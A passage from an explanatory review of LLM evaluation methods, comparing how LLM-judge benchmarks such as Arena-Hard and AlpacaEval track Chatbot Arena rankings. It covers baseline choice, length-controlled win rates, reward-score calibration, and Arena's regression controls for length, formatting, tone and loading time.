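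A larger comparison by Li and colleagues gives better evidence about the older tests. It used 20 of the strongest models on Chatbot Arena in April 2024. The fourth column of the table gives the number of wrongly ordered pairs, calculated from Kendall's correlation assuming no ties. The last column gives the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals on the test do not overlap.

| Test | Spearman | Kendall | Wrong pairs out of 190 | Pairs clearly separated |
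|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.93 | 0.80 | 19 | 87% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.92 | 0.78 | 21 | 83% |
| MT-Bench | 0.90 | 0.64 | 34 | 23% |

The three tests have similar Spearman correlations, but MT-Bench ranked about 15 more pairs incorrectly than Arena-Hard. It also separated fewer than a quarter of the pairs with confidence, so its ranking could easily change with another set of questions. A rank correlation alone doesn't show whether a test can tell two similar models apart, which a developer needs it to do when checking whether a new version is better.

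Li and colleagues give a test one point for each pair of models that both the test and the arena separate clearly and in the same order. They subtract a point if the orders differ, and give zero if either ranking doesn't clearly separate the pair. The average was 0.91 for Arena-Hard, 0.83 for AlpacaEval and 0.27 for MT-Bench.

These comparisons can't show which part of a test makes it better, because the tests differ in their prompts, judges and forms of verdict. Gao and colleagues changed one part at a time and found that Arena-Hard's prompts always gave higher correlations with the arena than AlpacaEval's did. Its five-level verdicts nearly always did worse than simply asking the judge to pick a winner. Arena-Hard's good results therefore seem to come from its prompts. With suitable settings, using the open model Llama 3.1 70B as the judge instead of GPT-4 still gave a Spearman correlation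 of 0.93. But agreement with voters fell sharply when Gao and colleagues ranked only models of similar strength, as expected from the range effect.

### How much does the baseline matter?

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with one baseline to save money. With 22 models and 750 prompts, comparing every pair takes 173,250 verdicts, while using a single baseline takes about 16,500. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much this shortcut reduces accuracy. They used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on the second version of Arena-Hard and compared the resulting rankings with the arena's.

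With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation with the human ranking averaged 0.48 across the 22 baselines and was between 0.43 and 0.54 for 18 of them. The worst baseline was OpenAI's o3, with a correlation of 0.32 and about 34% of model pairs in the wrong order. The best was Qwen3 32B, with a correlation of 0.58 and about 21% of pairs in the wrong order.

o3 was also the strongest model in the set, which explains why it made a bad baseline. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If two models both lose to the baseline on a prompt, the verdicts give little or no information about which of the two is better. A very weak baseline has the same problem in reverse, because nearly everyone beats it. Models of middling strength worked best, and this pattern also appeared with the other four judges and on AlpacaEval's instructions.

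Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the two get different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline, and 61% with o3 Mini, the best on this measure. They calculated that a test would need 617 informative prompts to detect a small difference between two models, where one wins 55% of the informative comparisons. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,370 with o3. The test has only 750, too few to detect a difference this small even with a good baseline.

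Choosing the baseline by its agreement with voters would be a mistake. DeepSeek-V3's ranking had a correlation of 0.495 with the human ranking when it compared all pairs, but 0.58 when it compared each model only with Qwen3 32B. A small part of the data is unlikely to be more accurate than all of it, so the best of the 22 baselines probably looks good partly by luck, as does the best of many reader models. It is safer to avoid the strongest and weakest models as baselines, which a developer can do without looking at the human ranking of the models under test. The right choice also changes as models improve, because a baseline that was mid-ranked last year may now lose to every serious competitor.

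Comparing all pairs brought little improvement on average, so a bad baseline can't explain most of the disagreement with voters. In those comparisons, the five judges' correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.51. This is far below the 0.80 that Arena-Hard reached in 2024, but the prompts, judges and models had all changed, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models being closer together.

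### Errors in rating points

A correlation doesn't show how far off a predicted rating is. Lushtaku and colleagues measured this directly. They took 2,000 arena battles from 2025 involving 20 models, replaced the voters with a judge, and fitted new ratings to the judge's verdicts. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the program converted the two scores into a probability:

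$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3\,(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If answer A gets 10 and answer B gets 9, the probability that A wins is 0.57. If B gets 1, it is 0.94. Fitting the ratings to these probabilities gave smaller errors than fitting them to plain wins and losses, because doubtful verdicts then had less influence.

The judge's rating of a model differed from the voters' rating by an average of 54 points. For two equally good models, an error of that size would predict a 58–42 split instead of 50–50. A developer could accept this error when placing a new model among strong, average and weak ones, but not when deciding whether it belongs in third or eighth place, because the whole top ten may span little more than 54 points.

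In a related test, Lushtaku and colleagues compared several judges on 100 questions. The general-purpose judges' Spearman correlations with the human ranking were between 0.67 and 0.78, lower than older tests had reported. The team attributes this to its choice of models, which were stronger and closer in ability. The intervals were wide (0.36 to 0.91 for Gemma, for example), so the team could not tell which judge ranked models best. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on single battles, gave a clearer comparison. Gemma had one of the two highest values, a very low 0.17, but the researchers' own agreement with the voters was only 0.2 when they judged 200 battles.

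### Placing a new model with old votes

When a company releases a new model, an arena already has many human votes on older models, and language model judges can compare the new model with those older ones within hours. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ANCHOR, a method that first estimates how each judge differs from human voters. The simplest way to combine the votes with the judges' comparisons is to fit one Bradley-Terry model to both, as if judges and voters had the same preferences.

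ANCHOR assumes that a judge's verdicts follow

$$P(\text{judge prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = c\,(\theta_i - \theta_j) + h(x_i, x_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the models' ratings according to voters, in natural-logarithm units. The number $c$ is the judge's sensitivity to a difference that voters would notice, and $h$ is the judge's bias, which depends on features $x$ of the two answers, such as their length. The program estimates the old models' ratings from human votes, then estimates $c$ and $h$ for each judge from its verdicts on the same models. With those fixed, it looks for the rating of the new model that best fits the judges' verdicts on it. A last step corrects for errors in the earlier estimates.

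Suppose a judge prefers the new model to an old one 65% of the time. If the judge were a voter, that would put the new model 108 rating points ahead. But suppose the old data show that the judge favors the new model's type of answer, which adds 0.2 to $z$, and exaggerates differences, with a sensitivity of 1.5. A 65% share gives a $z$ of 0.619. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 leaves 0.279, or 49 points.

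Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on 20 models from Chatbot Arena, using 23,284 human votes and verdicts from ten judge models. They hid the human votes on one model at a time and predicted its rating. ANCHOR's typical error was about 32 rating points (0.182 in natural-logarithm units), compared with 50 for the method that treats judges as voters. It placed the hidden model an average of 0.55 places from its true position, while the best competing method was off by 0.85.

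ANCHOR was less successful at estimating its own uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, and in simulations ANCHOR's intervals came close to that. On the real data, they contained the rating from human votes for only 14 of the 20 models, when 19 would be expected. The simpler method's intervals were twice as wide and contained the human rating for 15. Some of the misses may come from noise in the human ratings, which the intervals don't account for. But the simulations also used data that fit ANCHOR's assumptions, and real judges may violate them. For example, the method assumes that a judge treats a new model's answers the way it treated similar answers from old models. If the features leave out something the judge favors, the new model's estimated rating can be wrong.

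More judge verdicts won't remove all the uncertainty in a new model's rating. In one simulation, Zhou and colleagues kept 1,000 human votes and increased the number of judge verdicts from 1,000 to 16,000. The uncertainty from judges shrank a great deal, while the uncertainty from human votes hardly changed. Human votes on the old models set the scale for the new model's rating, and judge verdicts can't set that scale.

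### The human ranking is not fixed either

All of these comparisons treat the arena's ratings as the correct answer. But the votes behind those ratings also depend on who votes, when, and on which pairs. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied whether voters' standards changed between May 2023 and August 2024. They used 1.26 million arena votes on pairs of unchanged models, such as dated versions that companies keep fixed.

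For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average base of about 17%. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The trend remained after adjusting for the prompts' language, topic and difficulty, and it also appeared for easy English questions, so harder prompts didn't explain it. Chen and colleagues think better models raised people's expectations, although the data can't rule out other influences that grew over the same months.

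The order of the models was more stable. In 2024, when most of the votes arrived, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, so a proxy that predicts only the order of models would have lost little accuracy. A proxy that predicts rating gaps could have been affected, because some rating methods, including the one in this study, count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. If the stronger model keeps winning 66.5% of decisive votes, but the proportion of votes that are decisive falls from 70% to 56%, roughly as it did in 2024, its overall score falls from 61.6% to 59.2% and its lead shrinks from 82 rating points to 65. A proxy tuned to the earlier votes would then overestimate the gap.

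The Bradley-Terry model is a second source of error in the ratings. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that its predictions are systematically wrong for related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against common opponents implied 60.3%. These percentages correspond to leads of 105 and 73 rating points.

An older theory of choice predicts that when two options are nearly identical, people compare them on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. It also predicts that choices between very different options depend more on taste. Across 1.8 million votes, the log-odds between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry predicted, which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. The factor was 1.26 for models of different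 sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Newer votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, but there were too few to measure it precisely.

This effect hardly matters for the leaderboard as a whole. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect, ratings moved by an average of 2.2 points and no two related models swapped places. It matters more to a developer comparing a new version of a model with the old one. A proxy that correctly predicts how often voters prefer the new version may seem to overstate the difference between the two, because the official ratings understate it. Direct votes between the two versions avoid this problem. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points. Votes against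 other models left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many there were.

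## How is the effect of length removed from a score?

A developer can raise a model's AlpacaEval score by telling the model to write more. GPT-4 Turbo is the baseline, so its ordinary answers have a win rate of 50% by definition. Prompting it to be as concise as possible lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and prompting it to give as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%. A regression can estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers and the baseline's were equally long. Researchers have also compared answers of matching length and adjusted reward models' scores for the average score at each length.

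### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, start from the judge's existing verdicts on 805 pairs of answers per model. They fit a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from a sum of terms. For a tested model $m$, the baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the probability that $m$ wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

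The first term is the difference between the models, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. In the second term, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi_m$ is the strength of the length effect for this model. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values set how much that difficulty matters for each model.

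The function tanh levels off at 1, so each further increase in length has a smaller effect on $z$. If $\phi_m$ is 0.66, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's adds 0.50 to $z$, and an answer two standard deviations longer adds 0.64.

The fitting has two stages. A joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard first estimates the difficulty of each instruction, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at 1. A separate regression for each model then estimates its $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ from its 805 verdicts, keeping the difficulties from the first stage, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. Both stages find the values that make the judge's verdicts most probable, with a penalty on large coefficients to prevent overfitting.

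To get the adjusted score, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, which removes the second term, and average the remaining probabilities over all the instructions:

$$\text{adjusted win rate} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(\theta_m - \theta_b) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x]}}$$

Suppose the model term is 0.3, the length term is 0.5 and the instruction term is zero. The sum is 0.8, which gives a win rate of 69%. Removing the length term lowers the sum to 0.3 and the win rate to 57%. If there are two instructions, with terms of +1 and −1, the probabilities without the length term are 79% and 33%, and the adjusted win rate is their average, 56%.

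The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and if A beats B 57% of the time, B beats A 43% of the time. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose these properties.

### What the regression achieved

The table shows how much four models' win rates changed between the concise and the detailed prompt, before and after the adjustment.

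| Model | Original win rate, concise to detailed | Adjusted win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15 points to 12, but its scores also rose, so the range shrank more in proportion to them. Some of the remaining range may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful. Length control did not stop other ways of inflating the score.

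Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried a wider range of lengths. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same instructions within five word limits and compared the results with its ordinary answers, which average 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Original win rate | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
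| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

Up to about 700 words, the regression removed most of the effect of length. It gave the longest answers a much lower score, although their original win rate had fallen by only four points. This is probably because hardly any of these answers were close in length to the baseline's, so the regression had to extrapolate to equal length from pairs with very different lengths. If every answer is much longer than the baseline's, tanh is close to 1 for all of them, and the regression can hardly separate the length term from the model term.

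On the leaderboard, the adjustment mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 1,140 characters per answer, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, which averaged 2,616 characters, went from 34.9% to 30.0% and fell eight places. Open models trained on preferences fell the most in rank, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers.

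With length control, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. If there were no ties, a model's typical distance from its arena rank fell from about four places to about two. But the evidence that length control improved the ranking is weak. Dubois and colleagues compared the two correlations with a bootstrap test, which recalculates them on random resamples of the data, and got a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

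A later paper, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller improvement on a newer arena ranking. The correlation rose from 0.927 to 0.975 with the February ranking used in the original study, but only from 0.944 to 0.953 with the August ranking, which included more models. The large gain may therefore have depended on which models were popular in early 2024.

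The method is still in use. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) reports length-controlled win rates within one or two points of the ordinary ones, and estimates that each comparison needs about 400 items. The small difference is expected, since two translations of the same text are usually similar in length. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses a similar regression, but keeps the actual length differences in the formula and calculates how much some other feature of an answer changes the judge's choice.

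### Comparing answers of similar length

A regression has to assume a shape for the length effect, such as the tanh curve. Comparing answers of similar length avoids that assumption. Hu and colleagues developed a test of this kind from a theory of why judges like long answers. They divide the quality of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

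Here $D$ is desirability, the probability that a judge would accept the answer, which depends on things like correctness and consistency but not on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, and it usually grows with length. The formula adds a probability to an entropy without specifying their relative weights, so it works better as a hypothesis than as a way to calculate a score.

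Their experiments support the basic idea. When they pasted GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times in a row, the text got longer without adding information, and its win rate against the ordinary answers fell below 50%. Long answers full of unrelated details also lost. More thorough answers won more often, and concise ones won less often.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a similar test of five judges. In 50 pairs, the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding new facts. The Claude judge had a slight bias toward the shorter answer, with a score of −0.12. In another set of pairs, the longer answer was more complete, and Claude chose it 96% of the time. So a judge may favor longer answers because they are more complete.

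Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca to keep length from affecting the comparison. It has five sets of reference answers by GPT-4 Turbo, one for each word range in the table above. Each tested answer is compared with a reference from the same range. They checked it with 25 people who work in technology or study it. The table gives win rates for GPT-4 Turbo under three prompts, the last of which asked for detail, relevance and logic.

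| Prompt | People, usual baseline | Judge, usual baseline | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant, logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled win rate differs from people's verdicts with the usual baseline by an average of 16 points, and Hu and colleagues conclude from this that it is badly aligned with human preference. The comparison is unfair because those people saw answers of different lengths, while the regression estimates what would happen at equal length. Compared with people's verdicts on answers matched for length, the regression's average error is 5.7 points. The judge's verdicts on matched answers were closer, with an average error of about one point.

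Length matching also has problems. The ranges are 200 words wide, so a 30-word answer can still be compared with a 190-word reference. Asking for 900 words on a simple question may produce a poor reference that is easy to beat. And two models that write answers of different lengths are compared with different references, so a difference in their win rates can come from the references.

This last problem affects the clearest use of the method. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after training on ranked pairs of answers (DPO), which made the answers longer. At 70 billion parameters, the average length rose from 184 words to 267. The win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points with references matched for length. At 7 billion parameters, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. If the references are equally strong at every length, longer answers account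 for about a sixth of the improvement in the larger model and a third in the smaller one.

An easier way to match answers by length is to keep only the pairs that are already similar in length. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on a family of medical models, reports that one model's win rate was 58.8% on all pairs and 56.9% on pairs within 20% of each other in length. With a different judge, the figures were 52.8% and 48.1%, so the model went from slightly ahead to slightly behind. In four other comparisons, only 6 to 50 of the 516 questions had answers of similar length, too few for a reliable result.

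### Subtracting the usual reward for a given length

Reward models can also favour long answers, but they score each answer separately, so there is no baseline length to match. Huang and colleagues correct their scores after training. They assume that the score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(|x|)$$

One method estimates the length bias in a score as the average score of answers of about the same length, then subtracts it. Suppose answer A has 2,000 characters and a score of 4.0, and answer B has 800 characters and a score of 3.5. If answers of about 2,000 characters average 3.6 and those of about 800 average 2.8, A's adjusted score is 0.4 and B's is 0.7, so B ranks higher. A refined version fits a smooth curve through the scores, giving more weight to answers close in length. It needs no new human judgments, and adjusting 300,000 scores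 takes 30 seconds on one processor.

Subtracting the estimated length bias works only if long answers are no better than short ones on average. Otherwise it also removes some real quality. Huang and colleagues offer a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated bias, but one can't tell from the scores alone how much to subtract.

The method raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The largest gain was 9.2 points and the largest loss was 1.0. The simpler method of subtracting a fixed amount per character raised the average by 2.2 points.

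They also had eight reward models with clear length bias rank the models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard. With the refined adjustment, the Spearman correlation with the February arena ranking rose for all eight, by an average of 0.10. With the August ranking, it rose for six and fell for two, and the average gain was only 0.01. One reward model's correlation rose from 0.906 to 0.951, while another's fell from 0.868 to 0.822. The regression used in AlpacaEval gave similar results, so the smaller gains on the newer ranking don't seem to be specific to one method of adjustment.

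Adjusted scores were more clearly useful for training. Huang and colleagues used a reward model to choose the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, and trained Llama 3 8B on these pairs with DPO. Training on pairs chosen with the original scores raised the length-controlled win rate from 23.9% to 41.8%, while using the adjusted scores raised it to 51.4%. The adjusted scores also led to shorter answers, averaging 1,867 characters instead of 2,404.

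A training method that discourages length would probably do well on a length-controlled test, so it also needs to be tested in other ways. The average on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following was 62.7 before training, 60.5 after training with the original scores and 61.9 after training with the adjusted ones. The adjustment therefore prevented most of the drop.

### Do judges weigh length as people do?

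In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although the two summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. Without people's choices on the same pairs, that figure can't show whether the judges favored length more than people do.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared judges and people directly. They used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with voters' choices, and about 2,780 answers from BigGen Bench, where people graded answers on a five-level scale. Their model, Bridge, assumes that

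$$S_{\text{judge}} = \beta\, S_{\text{human}} + \gamma X$$

where $S_{\text{judge}}$ and $S_{\text{human}}$ are the underlying scores behind the verdicts, and $X$ is a feature such as length. The real model includes many features at once. A positive $\gamma$ means that the judge values the feature more than people do, and a negative one means that people value it more.

The length coefficient was negative for every judge on both datasets. On the arena data it ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano, and was −0.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge. A coefficient of −0.90 means that if people like two answers equally and the answers differ only in length, by one standard deviation, GPT-4 Turbo would choose the shorter one 71% of the time, ignoring ties. A judge with a negative coefficient may still usually choose the longer answer, but less often than people would.

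The prompts may explain part of the result. On the arena data, the prompts for the three open judges called for concise answers. The prompts for the GPT judges did not, but those judges also had negative coefficients.

Disagreement about qualities other than length is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Suppose people and a judge both add 0.4 to an answer's score for each standard deviation of length, but one point in the judge's assessment of everything else predicts only half a point in people's. The best prediction of the human score is then half the judge's score plus 0.2 for each standard deviation of length. Bridge would estimate $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = -0.4$, as if the judge undervalued length, although both weigh it equally. Judges often agree only loosely with voters on single battles, so this could account for some of the gap.

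The sign also depends on how Maia Polo and colleagues measured length. They used principal component analysis to combine the counts of characters, words, sentences and distinct words into one number. The method can produce a number that either rises or falls with length, and the published procedure has no step that fixes the direction. The researchers interpret higher values as longer text, but if higher values meant shorter text, the conclusion would be reversed.

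The human study by Hu and colleagues gives some independent support for their interpretation. Changing GPT-4 Turbo's prompt from concise to detailed raised its win rate against the usual baseline by 50.8 points among people and 49.9 points with the judge. The increases were 40.5 and 39.7 points for Llama 3 70B, and 36.3 and 29.5 for Qwen1.5 72B. People responded to the longer answers at least as strongly as the judge did, although the detailed answers also contained more information.

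A small piece of evidence points the other way. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined the 40 interview excerpts on which the judge and people disagreed most. Ten were short replies such as "mm-hmm", which the judge rated lower than people did on most measures. Such extreme cases may not be typical, and interview replies differ a great deal from chatbot answers.

Removing the length effect brought AlpacaEval closer to the arena, which is puzzling if voters value length more than judges do. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that they studied single answers, while Dubois and colleagues studied whole rankings. Both results could be right. In early 2024, the judge may have overrated the models with the longest answers for reasons other than length, for example because their developers had trained them on similar judges' preferences. Lowering those models' scores would then have improved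 the ranking even if the judge did not overvalue length. It would also have helped less once the mix of models changed, as it did with the August ranking.

Setting the length effect to zero also removes any preference for length that voters share with the judge. A proxy meant to predict votes has to include that preference, whether or not it should count. Bridge therefore corrects only for the difference between judges and people, as ANCHOR does when it places new models. If voters value length more than the judge does, that correction raises the scores of long answers, while length-controlled AlpacaEval usually lowers them.

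## How is the effect of formatting removed from a ranking?

Long answers usually contain more headings, bold type and lists than short ones. Voters who seem to like formatting may therefore just like long answers, or vice versa, and a regression can separate the two preferences only if it includes both length and formatting. Chatbot Arena's operators published a regression of this kind in August 2024 and called it style control. Unlike AlpacaEval's length control, which adjusts a judge's verdicts, style control adjusts human votes, so it changes the ranking that proxies are meant to predict.

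### Arena's regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method. For each answer, a program counts the tokens, headings, bold passages and lists. It finds the formatting by looking for Markdown, the plain-text symbols that chatbots use to mark it. The differences between the two answers then enter the Bradley-Terry model as extra terms:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k\, d_k, \qquad d_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

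Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' ratings in natural-logarithm units, $f_{k,A}$ is answer A's count for feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the strength of that feature's effect on votes. Normalizing puts the four features on a common scale, presumably by dividing each by its standard deviation. Fitting the ratings and the style coefficients $\gamma_k$ together gives the adjusted ratings, which are the fitted $\beta$ values.

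The regression can separate a model's rating from the effect of its style because the model's style varies between battles. If a model wins more often when it writes more than its opponent, the length coefficient goes up. If it wins equally often regardless of length, its success counts towards its rating.

The coefficients in 2024 were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Multiplying them by 400/ln(10), about 174, converts them to rating points. One unit of length corresponded to 43 points, compared with 3 to 5 points for one unit of each kind of formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses the same conversion for votes from a French arena.

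The following battle is invented but uses the real coefficients. It assumes a standard deviation of one third for the relative difference in length and one half for the other relative differences.

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | Relative difference | Normalized | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 600 | 300 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| Lists | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
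| Headings | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| Bold passages | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The contributions add up to 0.347, or 60 rating points. If the models have equal adjusted ratings, A should win 59% of such battles. If B's adjusted rating is 50 points higher than A's, the sum falls by 0.288 and A should still win 51% of the time, although B would win 57% if both answers had the same style. If all their battles looked like this one, the ordinary ranking would put A about 10 points ahead, while the adjusted ranking would put B 50 points ahead.

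### Which models moved in 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression with length alone, with formatting alone and with both. The table gives some models' ranks among all models on the arena. Models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
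| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had tied with much larger ones, dropped below most of the leading models. LMSYS said Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Its overall rank stayed at six, but three of the four listed models that had shared that rank fell below it. On a subset of harder prompts, Llama rose from fourth to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

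The different versions of the regression also show that a feature's coefficient depends on which correlated features are included. Without the length term, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold type from 0.019 to 0.056. Lists and bold type appear more often in long answers, so their coefficients then included some of the effect of length. Leaving out formatting changed the length coefficient much less, from 0.249 to 0.267.

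This probably explains why Claude 3 Opus rose to eighth place when the ranking was adjusted for formatting alone, but only to tenth when it was adjusted for both formatting and length. If Opus used little formatting for the length of its answers, a regression without a length term would raise its score too much. Adjusting for length raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rank, adjusting for formatting lowered it, and adjusting for both left it unchanged.

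Even when the regression includes all the correlated features, individual coefficients can be unreliable. If nearly every list comes with bold type, the votes can't show whether voters liked the lists or the bold type. This affects the adjusted ratings less, because they depend on the features' combined effect, which can be estimated from the votes.

### How Arena uses it now

Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that applies the same kind of adjustment to ratings from its own votes. Web search has been an exception since August 2025.

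Arena's corrections for the left-hand position and for models from the same company are also extra features in the regression. Arena gives the ease of adding features as one reason for using the Bradley-Terry model.

LMArena's released ranking code includes an example notebook for the style-controlled leaderboard. The site also releases a fraction of its votes, according to Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026. Outsiders can check the method on those votes, but they can't fully reproduce the current ratings without the rest.

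The coefficients from 2024 shouldn't be treated as constants. *RSI Arena* fitted its own for two stages of voting and got length coefficients of 0.169 (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370) and 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559), or 29 and 68 rating points. Both intervals include Arena's 0.249, so the length effect may have been equally strong in all three sets of votes, but a smaller arena can easily get an estimate that is far too high or too low.

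### Emoji and tone

By 2025, answers from newer models on the arena seemed more emotional than those from older ones, and the four original features could not capture that. In April, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added emoji count and the tone of the answers to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. It was told to ignore what the user had written.

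The tone coefficients were 0.0285 for very positive, 0.0146 for positive, −0.0258 for neutral and −0.0428 for negative. Length still had a far larger effect, with a coefficient of 0.2381. The emoji coefficient was −0.0039, equivalent to less than one rating point, so emoji had almost no effect on a model's rating once the regression controlled for length, formatting and tone.

With all these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Length and formatting may account for much of that movement, since the comparison was with the unadjusted ranking and the tone coefficients are small.

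Tone looks much more important without adjustment. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these win rates don't account for which model wrote each answer, and the more positive models may also have been better. The tone coefficients were also larger when Chen and colleagues did not control for length and formatting. The coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.0419 without these controls and 0.0285 with them, so very positive answers were probably also longer or more heavily formatted.

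Tone also depends on what the user asked for. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues think is due to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult. An adjustment for tone treats the insult as if it were only presentation.

A language model's classifications will also contain mistakes, while a count of headings is nearly exact. Random mistakes usually make a feature's effect look weaker than it is, so the regression can leave part of that effect in the ratings of models with a distinctive tone.

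### Loading time

People may also judge an answer by how long it takes to appear. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from votes in the company's chat application. The application sometimes shows a user two answers to the same message, one from the model already in the conversation and one from another model. The regression includes terms for which model was already in the conversation and for the differences in token count, formatting and loading time.

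Users preferred longer answers, more formatting and, surprisingly, slower answers. Scale AI suggests that people see a long wait as a sign of careful thinking, but notes that an unmeasured factor could also explain the correlation. The table gives some of the ranks.

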